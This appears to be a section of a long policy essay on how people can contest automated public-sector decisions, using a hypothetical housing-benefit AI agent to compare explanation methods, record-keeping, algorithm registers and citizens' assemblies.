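Civil servants also worried about who would complain. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods already report more stray rubbish than those in poorer ones and get better service as a result. If the city adjusted its system whenever someone objected, these residents might gain even more influence. Individual appeals against a benefit agent carry the same risk.

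Contracts and budgets were also obstacles. Supply contracts typically ran for three years, so when the city thought of a new transparency requirement midway, it sometimes had to wait for the next tender to add it. A successful pilot could take three to five years to reach daily use. Ten of the 17 interviewees worked in innovation and research, so they knew pilots better than everyday services, and the study did not include residents. Their account is still useful because the city has more experience of this than most.

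### Three explanations of one stopped payment

Suppose the tenant earns £1,300 a month, the income limit for housing benefit is £1,500, and the regulations don't count loans as income. Her sister lends her £400. The agent detects £1,700 coming into her account and checks a risk score, which gives a 0.72 probability of an overpayment. The office acts on anything above 0.6, so the agent stops her benefit. Her options for challenging the decision depend on the kind of explanation she gets.

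A feature-importance explanation lists how much each piece of data raised or lowered the score. LIME, a common method, makes many slightly altered copies of her record, runs them through the model and fits a straight line to the results. Suppose every £100 of deposits above her wages adds 0.05 to the score, and each of her three house moves in the past two years adds 0.07. She can see that the deposits added 0.20 and the moves 0.21, check both against her papers, and guess that her sister's transfer is part of the problem. But she doesn't learn that the office treated a loan as income, or whether 0.72 was a sensible estimate.

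A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the data that would have reversed the result, such as "you would have been paid if your deposits had been £250 lower". If the straight line holds over that range, this change lowers the score to 0.595. The tenant can look through her bank statement for anything over £250, find the loan, and argue that without it she would have been below the threshold. However, she would also have been paid if she had moved once instead of three times, which gives a score of 0.58. If the office sends her that explanation, she has no reason to think about the loan.

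A justification tied to a legal rule gives the rule, the facts and the conclusion: the limit is £1,500, the claimant's income was £1,700, so she has no right to benefit. She then knows why the office refused her. She can look up the definition of income, find that loans don't count, send a letter from her sister confirming the loan and ask for a new calculation. If the regulations did count loans, she would learn that her dispute was with the regulations themselves.

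The justification is the most useful of these to her, but an office could write it afterwards, and it might have little to do with why the agent stopped the payment. Offices may also be slow to provide one. Alfrink and colleagues found that Amsterdam put effort into explaining its systems but seemed less interested in justifying their decisions.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König argue that common explanation methods reveal little about whether a particular decision was correct. They separate the truth about a person from what the available data support. In their terms, stopping the tenant's benefit is normatively correct if she was overpaid, and epistemically correct if the true probability of an overpayment, given her data, is above the office's threshold. The office doesn't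 know whether she was overpaid or what the true probability is. It has only a model's estimate of that probability, calculated from data that may contain mistakes.

A LIME explanation might show the tenant's risk rising with every payslip she sends in. If she is right that this is absurd, the model must be inaccurate for somebody whose record resembles hers, but it may still be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts sufficient to fix the model's output. In each case, a clash between the explanation and a correct intuition shows that the model makes an error "somewhere" nearby. Most models make errors somewhere, so the office could concede the point and still refuse to pay.

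They suggest three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is proof that the data were wrong. If the office has recorded the tenant's income as £1,700, she can prove that it was £1,300 and ask what the model would have estimated with the right figure. For this she needs what they call what-if access, the chance to try a limited number of alternative inputs.

Another is relevant evidence that the model never considered. Suppose the office's database has a column for "deposits" instead of "income". Then £1,700 is accurate, and the tenant has no wrong figure to correct. Her sister's letter is new evidence about what the deposit was, but the model can't take letters as input, so nobody can simply rerun it. She has to persuade a person that the letter makes a difference to her case. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that this is hard to put into practice. The workshop's recommendation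 about facts outside the software is important here because, without it, her case could depend on how somebody labelled a column.

The third kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training a model, and different choices produce models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Say the office trains 100 of them, and 70 would stop the tenant's benefit while 30 would pay it. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This doesn't prove that she should be paid, but the office would find it hard to defend taking away her rent money based on one of those models without looking further.

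All of this holds the office to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to the decision-maker's principles or threshold. If an office gives no weight to the harm of wrongly stopping payments and sets its threshold at 3%, stopping payments to a tenant with a 5% probability of an overpayment is epistemically correct. She can still win by proving that she was paid the right amount, but she can't use this method to show that the 3% threshold is outrageous.

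*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets a lower standard, under which information supports a challenge if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. A counterfactual can sometimes show this. A job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she were white needs little else to support a challenge.

Most cases are harder. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. It would have helped him to know that a better score would have got him an interview. But he also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that the illness had little to do with how well he could do the job.

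It is also difficult to make sure that people receive the counterfactual they need. Many can be true of the same decision, and an organisation that wants to avoid a challenge can choose one that reveals no grounds for it. Checking them all soon becomes impractical, because characteristics have to be varied in combination as well as one at a time. For example, a model might treat white women and black men fairly but discriminate against black women. With four suspect characteristics there are 15 combinations to vary, and with ten there are 1,023.

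Counterfactuals are a roundabout way to find simple mistakes. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She might discover the error if she happened to receive a counterfactual about that ratio. The bank could more easily show her the record and ask whether it is right.

They propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The tenant could then ask about the £400 directly. The number of questions would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Their proposal also leaves it to the person to find the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues instead that whoever operates the system should have to demonstrate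 that a decision was fair.

### Checking the stated reason against the law

A computer could help check a justification. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a checker built for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. The checker is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a language model, which reads the text, with logic software, which tests whether a set of statements can all be true together.

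The language model, OpenAI's o1, first translated the state's eligibility rules into logical statements, each with a reference to its source. For each case, it then translated the county's stated reason for its decision. The researchers added the facts from the appeal hearing record. The logic software checked for contradictions between the rules, the facts, the reason and the outcome, and when it found one, it listed a small set of the rules involved.

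In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His monthly wages of $728.11 and unemployment benefits of $1,950.30 came to $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082. The checker found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the checker reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

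They did the same with 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The checker correctly classified every original and reversed case in the first four categories and 90% of those on student status. It was worse at finding the right rule, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and irrelevant rules lower the score.

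This was an easy test because reversing outcomes creates errors no competent official would make, such as telling a man that he qualifies for benefits because he earns too much. Real notices are more likely to omit an exemption or apply last year's limit, and the test doesn't show whether the checker would detect those errors. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also stress that a contradiction means only that the stated reason fails, and the decision itself may still be right.

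A wrong decision can also pass the check. If the tenant's file lists £1,700 as income, the office's justification is consistent with the rules and would pass. If the file recorded £400 of that as a loan, the checker should reject the justification. The result depends on what is in the file, which the housing office's agent compiles.

### What an agent would have to keep

Landau and colleagues recommended that an agency be able to reproduce any decision when it is challenged, with the same inputs giving the same output. This is feasible for a fixed rule or a risk score, but an agent built on a language model may take different steps each time it handles the same file. By the time of the appeal, the databases it searched may have changed and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. Applied strictly, the recommendation would keep many agents out of benefit decisions. A government that wants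 to use them anyway needs to record what each agent does as it makes a decision.

For the tenant, a useful record would contain at least the following.

| What the office keeps | What the tenant can find out |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions, with their date and the name of whoever approved them | Whether managers told it to look only for overpayments |
| Every search, with the full list of results | Whether it looked for evidence in her favour, and what it found but never opened |
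| Every tool call (a request to a database, risk model or other program) and the reply | Whether it used old wage data or another person's record |
| Every page she sent, marked as opened or unopened | Whether her sister's letter reached the agent |
| The summary, its earlier drafts and the evidence that the agent set aside | What disappeared along the way |
| The pages that the official opened before signing | Whether a person saw the letter |
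| The versions of the model and tools | Whether an expert can repeat the process |

In a note for Contestability on the US tax agency's pilot, Kerry Thornhill asks what an institution must keep so that a person can find out what a summary left out. Omissions are hard to spot because an agent leaves no record of what it never looked for. An advocate can detect them only by comparing what the agent used with what was available to it, so the office must also keep the search results the agent didn't open and the pages it didn't use. The office can't just ask the agent for its reasons later, because the agent would generate a plausible new text, which might even discuss a letter it had never opened.

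If the model is still available, the office could also test for the tenant whether an omission mattered. Because the agent's answers vary, the office might run it 20 times on the file as it stood and 20 times with the sister's letter in plain view. If the agent recommended stopping the benefit in 18 of the first 20 runs but only four of the second 20, the missing letter probably made the difference.

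Such records have drawbacks. They would contain private details about the sister and the landlord, and most tenants would need help to read them. Huang and Grote warn that people who understand how a system decides can also manipulate it, and that the better-off are usually best placed to do so. Many agencies would first have to improve their record-keeping considerably. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks its procedures for checking data quality in high-impact AI models.

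### Seeing the objective without being able to change it

With good records and a proper justification, the tenant has a much better chance of getting her benefit back. Contestable design can also help change a rule. One of the Amsterdam interviewees thought that when ten people make the same complaint, the city should look for a fault instead of treating them as difficult. If the housing office checked its appeals for repeated complaints, it might notice that many involved family loans and correct the rule for everyone.

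The records might also show the tenant that managers told the agent to recover as much overpaid money as possible, and who approved that instruction. She could show the instruction to a journalist or a tenants' union, and public registers could let people see such instructions without having to appeal. But the official reviewing her case can only restore her payment, not change the instruction.

Some of the workshop's recommendations come closer to the objective. Landau and colleagues want affected people to be involved or represented from the first discussions of a system's scope. They also expect officials to be clear about their goals, such as whether they want to enrol more or fewer people in a programme. Tenants who took part that early could argue for paying every correct claim on time. But the agency would still make the decision, and if it preferred to enrol fewer people, it could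 meet the second recommendation by saying so.

Alfrink and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their interviews. They drew public AI as a circuit in which voters elect policymakers, developers turn policy into software, and the software's decisions affect the voters. People can intervene by appealing decisions or by taking part in development or policymaking. Officials can monitor appeals and report patterns to developers or policymakers. Amsterdam concentrated on individual appeals and participation in development. Most participation took place within particular projects and had no effect on the policy behind them. The city also had no routine for revising its software when a newly elected council changed the policy.

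The researchers recommended more participation in policymaking and better reports to policymakers about appeals. In the housing office, the minister would learn from such reports how many tenants had wrongly lost their rent money under the current instruction. She would then have to decide whether that was too many, and the agent's design would not require her to ask the tenants.

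## The case for public registers of government algorithms

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms or AI systems that public bodies use, with set information on each. The housing office's records can show that managers told the agent to maximise recovered overpayments, but the tenant sees them only after her benefit has stopped and she has asked for them. A register would let anyone read that instruction beforehand. Supporters first argue that people can't contest a system they don't know exists. A tenant who thinks a caseworker stopped her payment will argue about her payslip and never ask why the office picked her.

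Most tenants will never open a register, and supporters don't expect them to. But a journalist who read one could notice that the agent's only measure of success is money recovered. A lawyer with six clients who had lost their benefit could find out what their cases had in common, and a councillor or member of parliament could ask the head of the service to defend the figures in public. Any of these readers could act for all 4,000 tenants who wrongly lost their payments in a year, including those who never appealed. To do so, they need a register entry that contains the right information and a body they can take it to.

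### Who reports

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first registers in September 2020. When *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) examined them, the two cities had published eight entries. Most of Helsinki's five concerned chatbots. Amsterdam's three covered parking checks, the sorting of residents' complaints, and a model that estimated how likely people were to be letting their homes illegally to tourists.

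Other governments took up the idea quickly, and *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports an international count of 69 active repositories by 2024. But few governments make registration compulsory. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey of 36 countries, 35 of which used AI somewhere in government. Only three had a mandatory repository, and another ten relied on optional contributions.

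The Dutch national register, launched in 2022, accepts entries from public bodies at every level. By April 2026, more than 500 bodies had registered over 1,300 algorithms, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported that a large majority of parliament had voted to make the government register every new high-risk algorithm. In a later motion, Six Dijkstra (2025) asked each ministry for a plan to also register "impactful" algorithms, including those that select people by risk. But in September 2025 the interior ministry told parliament in its letter *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that a legal duty to register algorithms was not yet appropriate. Ministries had nevertheless promised to list their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year.

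The UK introduced a transparency standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Das and Guha found 133 British records in mid-2026, with almost every field filled in. Mackenzie-Gray Scott counted more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts, which suggests that many systems have no record. However, one system can involve several contracts, and many of the contracts may belong to bodies outside central government.

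American federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI uses since December 2020. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people about AI, let them opt out, and give them human review and an appeal. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals but dropped notice and the opt-out. A journalist may therefore be able to look up an AI system even though the new memorandum does not require the agency to tell the people affected by it.

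Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. It lists 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Each entry gives details such as the system's purpose, users, stage of development, data sources, supplier and intended results, and whether it uses personal information.

Officials also have to decide what counts as AI. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the AI Act give logistic regression, a common technique for risk scores, as an example of a technique that is not an AI system. If a register adopted that definition, the housing office might have to list its agent but not the risk score the agent uses. Or it might list the two separately, with neither entry explaining how a payment comes to be stopped. Peljto and colleagues cite an argument that governments should instead describe the whole decision-making system, which would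 suit agents much better. The AI Act also requires a public database of high-risk systems, but puts those used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section the public cannot see.

### Questions never asked and questions left blank

Das and Guha searched for national registers in June and July 2026 and added collections that cover many countries. They gathered 8,368 records about AI in 72 countries, then matched each source's questions to 23 common fields, such as data, human involvement and legal basis. Two sources can list the same system, so the total is a count of records rather than systems.

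A register entry may say nothing about appeals because the register's form has no field for them, which Das and Guha call structural omission, or because the agency left the field blank, which they call reporting omission. Somebody has to redesign the form to fix a structural omission, and get the agency to fill in the field to fix a reporting omission.

Das and Guha compared the questions in 16 sources:

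| Information | Sources that ask for it |
|---|---|
| Name of the system and responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description; stage of development or use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| Outside evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
| How to appeal | 1 (United States) |

Someone using most of these registers could therefore learn that the housing office had an agent and which department ran it, but not whether anyone outside the office had checked it or how to object.

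The American inventory has fields for 21 of the 23 kinds of information, more than any other source, but agencies fill in only 54.9% of them on average and often leave out the appeals process. Argentina's has only five, which are always filled in. The American record is still more informative, with an average of between 11 and 12 completed fields. Blank fields can also be useful, because a reporter can ask an agency why it left out the appeals process. An Argentine official can correctly reply that this information wasn't required.

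A system may exist even if it doesn't appear in a register. Das and Guha compared the 1,507 records in the Dutch national register with 168 Dutch records in a European collection and could confirm only nine matches. They may have missed some matches where the two lists named or described the same system differently, but a lawyer who finds nothing in one list should still search others.

Systems also tend to appear in registers late, which makes their objectives harder to change. Among records that gave a stage, about half described systems already in use, 26.9% described systems in development, and only 0.3% described systems still being planned. By the time the housing office's agent appeared in a register, managers would probably have chosen its objective and signed a contract with a supplier.

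### What readers learn from an entry

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines how departments described the work around their systems in all 409 entries in Canada's register. Departments used 86% of the systems internally, but internal systems can still affect the public. One, for example, looks for employment-insurance cases in which recalculating the benefit would not change it. If the system wrongly flags a case and nobody recalculates the benefit, the claimant gets no new decision to appeal.

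Departments seldom explained in their entries how they trained staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Some described a system as a pilot and acknowledged that its results were uncertain. Others promised accuracy and reliability, and still others did not mention possible mistakes, even for tasks such as sorting or summarising documents, where mistakes are certain. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Das and colleagues call the result "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries and not the systems in use, so their findings show what an outsider can learn. A department may have good training that it didn't mention.

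*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of one entry from a Dutch city's register. The entry described Avola, a program that applies fixed legal rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The study involved eight people whose job is to scrutinise government: four from the city, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. The researchers mapped the system using the entry and other public documents, and six of the participants then marked what was missing or unclear.

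The entry was fuller than most. It listed the data, the relevant laws and the caseworker's role, and it described how to complain, although Das and Guha found no field for appeals in the national register. It recorded the city's assessments of the effects on data protection and fundamental rights only as "yes", without the findings or the names of those involved. The civil society participants couldn't tell whether the assessments applied to the current version of the software, what happened to complaints, or whether caseworkers had enough time to disagree with the program. An ombudsman's researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

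De Troya and colleagues then obtained the fundamental rights assessment from the city. The city had been asked how it measured errors and had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But without an error rate, an ombudsman or a court would struggle to establish whether the program was working properly, and nobody could tell from the "yes" in the register that the rate was missing.

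Germany has no federal register, only several platforms with different aims. Peljto and colleagues turned a detailed proposal for a national register into a checklist and applied it to the two main platforms. One is a voluntary catalogue for public administration, which described 115 active systems in May 2026. Its fields for data protection assessments were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. The other is mostly a showcase for research and industry, and publishes nothing about risk. Neither gives the public a way to report a problem with a particular entry. The researchers had only public access, so they marked some items as impossible to check, such as how the platforms verify what they publish.

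### "Dutch comfort" and the defenders' reply

In 2020 the philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers as a way to make AI a normal public utility. He argued that officials would behave better simply because someone might be watching. Cath and Jansen replied that the registers offered only "Dutch comfort", the consolation that things could be worse.

Cath and Jansen objected first that the cities had registered harmless systems and left out welfare and policing, where AI had done the most damage. Amsterdam's register, for example, listed the city's own experiment with crowd-monitoring cameras but not the police's facial recognition trials in the same places. In 2021 the city removed two entries from the register's homepage, including the one on crowd monitoring, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why. They doubted that outside scrutiny would be enough, because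 the few experts, campaigners and journalists who do it are short of money and time. They also feared that once a system was in a register, people would discuss how to run it and stop asking whether the city should have it at all. They used the term "ethics theater" for praising visible but limited transparency measures while ignoring their political context and who holds the power.

Defenders can point out that the Dutch registers have changed since then. The city that de Troya and colleagues studied had registered Avola, labelled it high risk and published the laws it applies. Officials also claim less for the registers than they used to. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the Dutch interior ministry, told Digital Government that registration is "just the starting point" for a discussion that should include whether to discontinue some systems. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads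 Amsterdam's work on digital rights, argued that without transparency people can't effectively challenge decisions when things go wrong. The government runs Digital Government, which published both remarks, but both officials concede much of the criticism.

Supporters and critics of registers can both cite SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. Campaigners won a court ruling against it before any register existed, so they evidently didn't need one to find or defeat it. A defender of registers would answer that they should not have had to sue over a system whose workings the government kept secret. Cath and Jansen thought it unlikely that the government would have registered SyRI even if it could have. The government's secrecy about how SyRI worked was central to the court case. This is good evidence that secrecy can help to defeat a system in court, but it doesn't show that a register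 entry would have had the same effect.

*Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) found that Dutch watchdogs and oversight authorities did not consider the registers useful. Nieuwenhuizen did see a possible benefit inside public bodies, because officials filling in an entry must consider whether the system is justified, what law allows it and what could go wrong. She concluded that registers were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". An official who has to write down a bad threshold might well drop it. That would help tenants, but it would depend on the official's conscience and give tenants no power over the agent.

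Councillors may not use the registers much either. *Catching the bad apples to keep up the good work* (Kersing, Oldenhof and colleagues, 2025) describes political discussion of digital welfare in Dutch local government as surprisingly limited, despite evidence of harm.

A register also risks making the public trust a system before anyone can challenge it, which Gaikwad and colleagues call "legitimacy before protection". They found that agencies in North Carolina already had to make their AI systems visible to the state, while AI-specific procedures for challenging and correcting decisions were still advisory. They present premature trust as a risk to test and have not shown that it has happened.

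### An entry for the housing-benefit agent

A useful entry would let an outsider judge what the agent is for, how often it gets things wrong, and who could change it. If, as before, 400 wronged tenants appeal and 300 win, and nobody else appeals, the housing office could publish an entry like this:

| Field | Entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Maximise recovered overpayments; no deduction for wrongly stopping a payment. The approving manager's name and the date follow | Dispute the goal without first losing a payment |
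| Threshold | The agent stops payments when the estimated probability of an overpayment is above 0.6; the average for stopped claims is 0.75 | Argue for a higher threshold, or test the estimates |
| Results last year | 200,000 claims, 10,000 stops, 400 appeals, 300 reversals | See how few people appeal and how many of them win |
| Error rate | 40% of stops wrong, in a random check of 400 files | Estimate how many people the agent has harmed |
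| Responsible official | The head of the service, who can change the instructions; the minister, who sets the policy | Write to someone with the power to act |
| Challenging a decision | An independent tribunal, with the deadline and sources of free advice | Appeal |
| Challenging the objective | None | Ask why there is no such route |
| History | Every earlier version of the entry, with dates | Check whether an old objective has returned |

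The office needs to publish more than a single reversal rate. It reversed 75% of the decisions that tenants appealed but only 3% of all its stops, so the agent can look terrible or excellent depending on which rate is published. The reversal rates in *Mathews v. Eldridge* depended just as much on how they were calculated. Neither of the office's figures is close to the true error rate of 40%. Finding that rate requires checking a random sample of all stops, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within about five percentage points of the true rate. An independent auditor would do this more credibly than the team that runs the agent.

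A statistician could also compare the agent's estimates with the results. If the average estimated risk of overpayment for stopped claims is 0.75 and the estimates are accurate, about a quarter of the 10,000 stops should be wrong. The random check suggests that 4,000 are, 1,500 more than expected. So she could show, without seeing the agent's code or anyone's bank statements, that it overestimates the risk.

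Some secrecy is reasonable. The ACM, the Dutch competition and consumer regulator, told Digital Government that it describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms because full disclosure could undermine its oversight. The housing office might also refuse to list every pattern that makes a claim look suspicious. But a fraudster would gain little from knowing the objective, the error rate or the name of the head of the service. Even knowing the threshold would not help him much unless he could also calculate his own score.

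The office would already have most of this information, apart from the error rate, and could keep the entry up to date at little cost. It would have to write "none" under the route for challenging the objective, because no such route exists. A journalist might write about that, and a member of parliament might ask the minister about it, but the register would not oblige anyone to create a route.

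## The case for citizens' assemblies and councils of affected people

A housing office that lists no way to challenge its agent's objective could create one. Supporters of deliberative democracy, which bases decisions on public discussion as well as votes, would bring a group of people together, give them time and evidence, and ask them what the agent should pursue. Some supporters would draw the group by lot from the whole population, while others would fill it with people whose benefits are at stake.

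### From shared reasons to a random sample

The case starts with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a free and reasoned discussion. An office that tells its AI agent to maximise recovered overpayments therefore owes tenants reasons that they can weigh as well as any taxpayer can. It could justify the instruction by saying that fraud takes money from people who need it, but not by saying that tenants rarely vote.

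Nobody can hold that discussion with millions of people, and elections and ordinary polls are poor substitutes. An election bundles the agent with hundreds of other issues, and a poll may ask people about something they have never considered. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced information, let them argue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The method assumes that a good sample is a small copy of the population, which Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the microcosm hypothesis. If that assumption holds, the second survey estimates what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn and discuss.

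Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, thinks an assembly could make laws as well as give advice. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argued that people who think in different ways can solve problems better together than a group of similar experts can, and that a lottery is a simple way to get this variety. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argued that people chosen by lot can legitimately represent others without being elected, because everyone has the same chance of being chosen.

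Every step of this argument is disputed. Habermas relied on parliaments and a lively public debate. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a deliberative poll reports a hypothetical opinion, and that participants choose among options somebody else wrote. Landemore's argument about variety works best when some answers are better than others. A varied group is more likely to notice that the agent counts family loans as income, because somebody in it will have borrowed from a sister. Variety helps less with deciding how much recovered money would justify wrongly stopping one tenant's rent, because that question has no correct answer.

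The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone outside an assembly must defer to a few people whom they didn't choose and who heard arguments they didn't hear. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) quotes her: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Landemore's supporters can reply that tenants already defer to the managers who wrote the agent's instructions. This reply is good if the alternative to an assembly is an unknown manager, but weaker if the alternative is a debate in parliament.

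### Sixty Belgians and three weekends

The organisers of Belgium's 2024 panel on AI posted invitations to 16,200 randomly chosen addresses, and 1,170 people, about 7%, volunteered, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). They then used stratification, sorting the volunteers into groups by characteristics such as region, language, age and sex, and drawing a set number from each group so that the panel would resemble the population.

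They deliberately departed from proportional selection in two ways, sending half of the invitations to people in less favourable economic circumstances, who volunteer less often, and giving a third of the 60 seats to people aged 16 to 25. Members received €320 and free childcare. Even with quotas, a panel can match the country on age and region but still contain unusually many people who enjoy meetings.

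The members first tried 15 AI applications and questioned experts. They next worked in small groups with facilitators, who keep discussions on topic and make sure quieter people get a turn. They then voted on each part of their text, and almost everyone supported all of it.

The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. The panel answered with nine messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that people should stay involved in decisions. Its members reasoned that people and machines both make mistakes, but people can be held accountable. They had time to apply this reasoning in detail only to medicine and defence, so a benefit office would find little specific guidance in their report.

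Belgian and EU representatives gave friendly but vague feedback at a ceremony, and an official promised to pass the work on to politicians. The government had hoped to influence the EU's priorities for 2024 to 2029, but negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act the previous December. In its press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the government acknowledged some differences between the citizens' concerns and the Act.

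Petit and Oleart, who observed the panel, call it "citizenwashing", meaning that it lent public approval to policies that officials and technology companies had already decided on. They report that none of the more than 40 experts came from trade unions or digital rights groups, and that the organisers changed the line-up for the last weekend because they thought members had become too critical of AI. The organisers also took the spread of AI for granted by asking about its "further evolution".

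The panel's text only partly fits this account. Its members called technology monopolies a danger to democracy if they ignore European values, and suggested a tax on robots to pay for training, which are not obviously the views of large technology companies. The stronger criticism is that nobody had to base any decision on the panel's work. The organisers had asked for a broad vision, which a government can welcome without changing any instructions.

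### An afternoon in Taiwan and two English juries

Taiwan held a deliberative poll based on Fishkin's model, and a related bill followed within weeks. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online to discuss how large internet platforms should use AI to keep information accurate. They considered whether to strengthen the platforms' self-regulation or government supervision, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats, help users and raise standards. They talked in groups of about ten, run by software that managed speaking time and prompted people who had said little.

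The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that support for most proposals fell slightly during the afternoon but stayed high. About 89% wanted platforms to detect AI-generated content. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points to 55.6%, so discussion can also reduce support for transparency.

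The survey let participants avoid the hardest choice, which was who should bear primary responsibility for accurate information. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that platforms should and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both. A panel that had to write one joint recommendation, as the Belgians did, would have had to address this contradiction.

In a conversation recorded on SayIt, Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, called the participants statistically representative. The ministry had matched them to the population by sex, age and region. However, about 88% had a degree. The target for people who needed a computer or the internet for work was 54%, but 93% of participants did. The ministry had sent 200,000 text messages and received only 1,760 valid replies.

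Tang also said that the assembly's three main suggestions had entered a draft anti-fraud law. The cabinet approved the package on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the law now requires six platforms to verify their advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours of an official notice. It is hard to tell how much the assembly contributed. The ministry wrote only that the draft would "correspond" to people's opinions. Tang said legislators already understood the problem because fraudsters had impersonated them, as celebrities. The assembly may have given them the confidence to act quickly on something they already wanted to do.

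In 2019, two English citizens' juries considered whether accuracy or explanation matters more when an AI system can't provide both, a question closer to the tenant's problem. Van der Veer and colleagues describe the juries in *Trading off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021). Each jury had 18 members and sat for five days. Jurors compared systems for diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation. They preferred accuracy in the two medical cases, but valued explanations at least as much in the other two.

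The UK's data protection regulator helped to commission the juries and drew on their findings for its 2020 guidance, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. The guidance is not binding, but the jurors had answered a question that the regulator needed to settle. A smaller British group, the People's Panel on AI, met in November 2023. Davies wrote in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) that many of the Belgian panel's messages echoed the People's Panel's findings, which suggests that such groups can reach similar conclusions about broad principles.

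Organisers continue to hold assemblies of this kind. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports 20 proposals by 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland. But members of the assemblies in Belgium, Taiwan and England discussed AI in general, private platforms or imaginary cases, and none of them set the objective of a system that a public body was about to use on them.

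### Seats for the people at risk

A tenant might object that a random sample is the wrong group to ask. Habermas's principle refers to everyone a rule might affect, but a rule can affect some of them much more than others. If the 200,000 housing benefit claimants are 3% of the population, the population is about 6.7 million. The £6 million that the agent recovers in a year is worth about 90 pence to each person, whereas the tenant could lose her home because of a wrong decision. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it.

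Affected people also know what they want better than others do. Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan surveyed more than 3,000 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to make welfare decisions faster but with more mistakes. Benefit claimants were less willing to accept this than non-claimants, who overestimated claimants' willingness. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary of the research, adds that a right of appeal barely changed claimants' views, and calls for involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems. Even a sympathetic panel of randomly chosen people could therefore misjudge what claimants want.

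A standing council can also check a year later whether the office has changed the agent's instructions, which an assembly cannot do because it breaks up after its last weekend.

Supporters of random selection reply that claimants have an interest in lenient checks, just as the office has an interest in recovering money. Caseworkers, landlords and people waiting for help also have a stake, and somebody has to decide who counts as affected. Whoever decides can fill a council with people who already belong to organisations and know how to get appointed, which is harder to do when members are chosen by lottery.

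### Amsterdam's Smart Check

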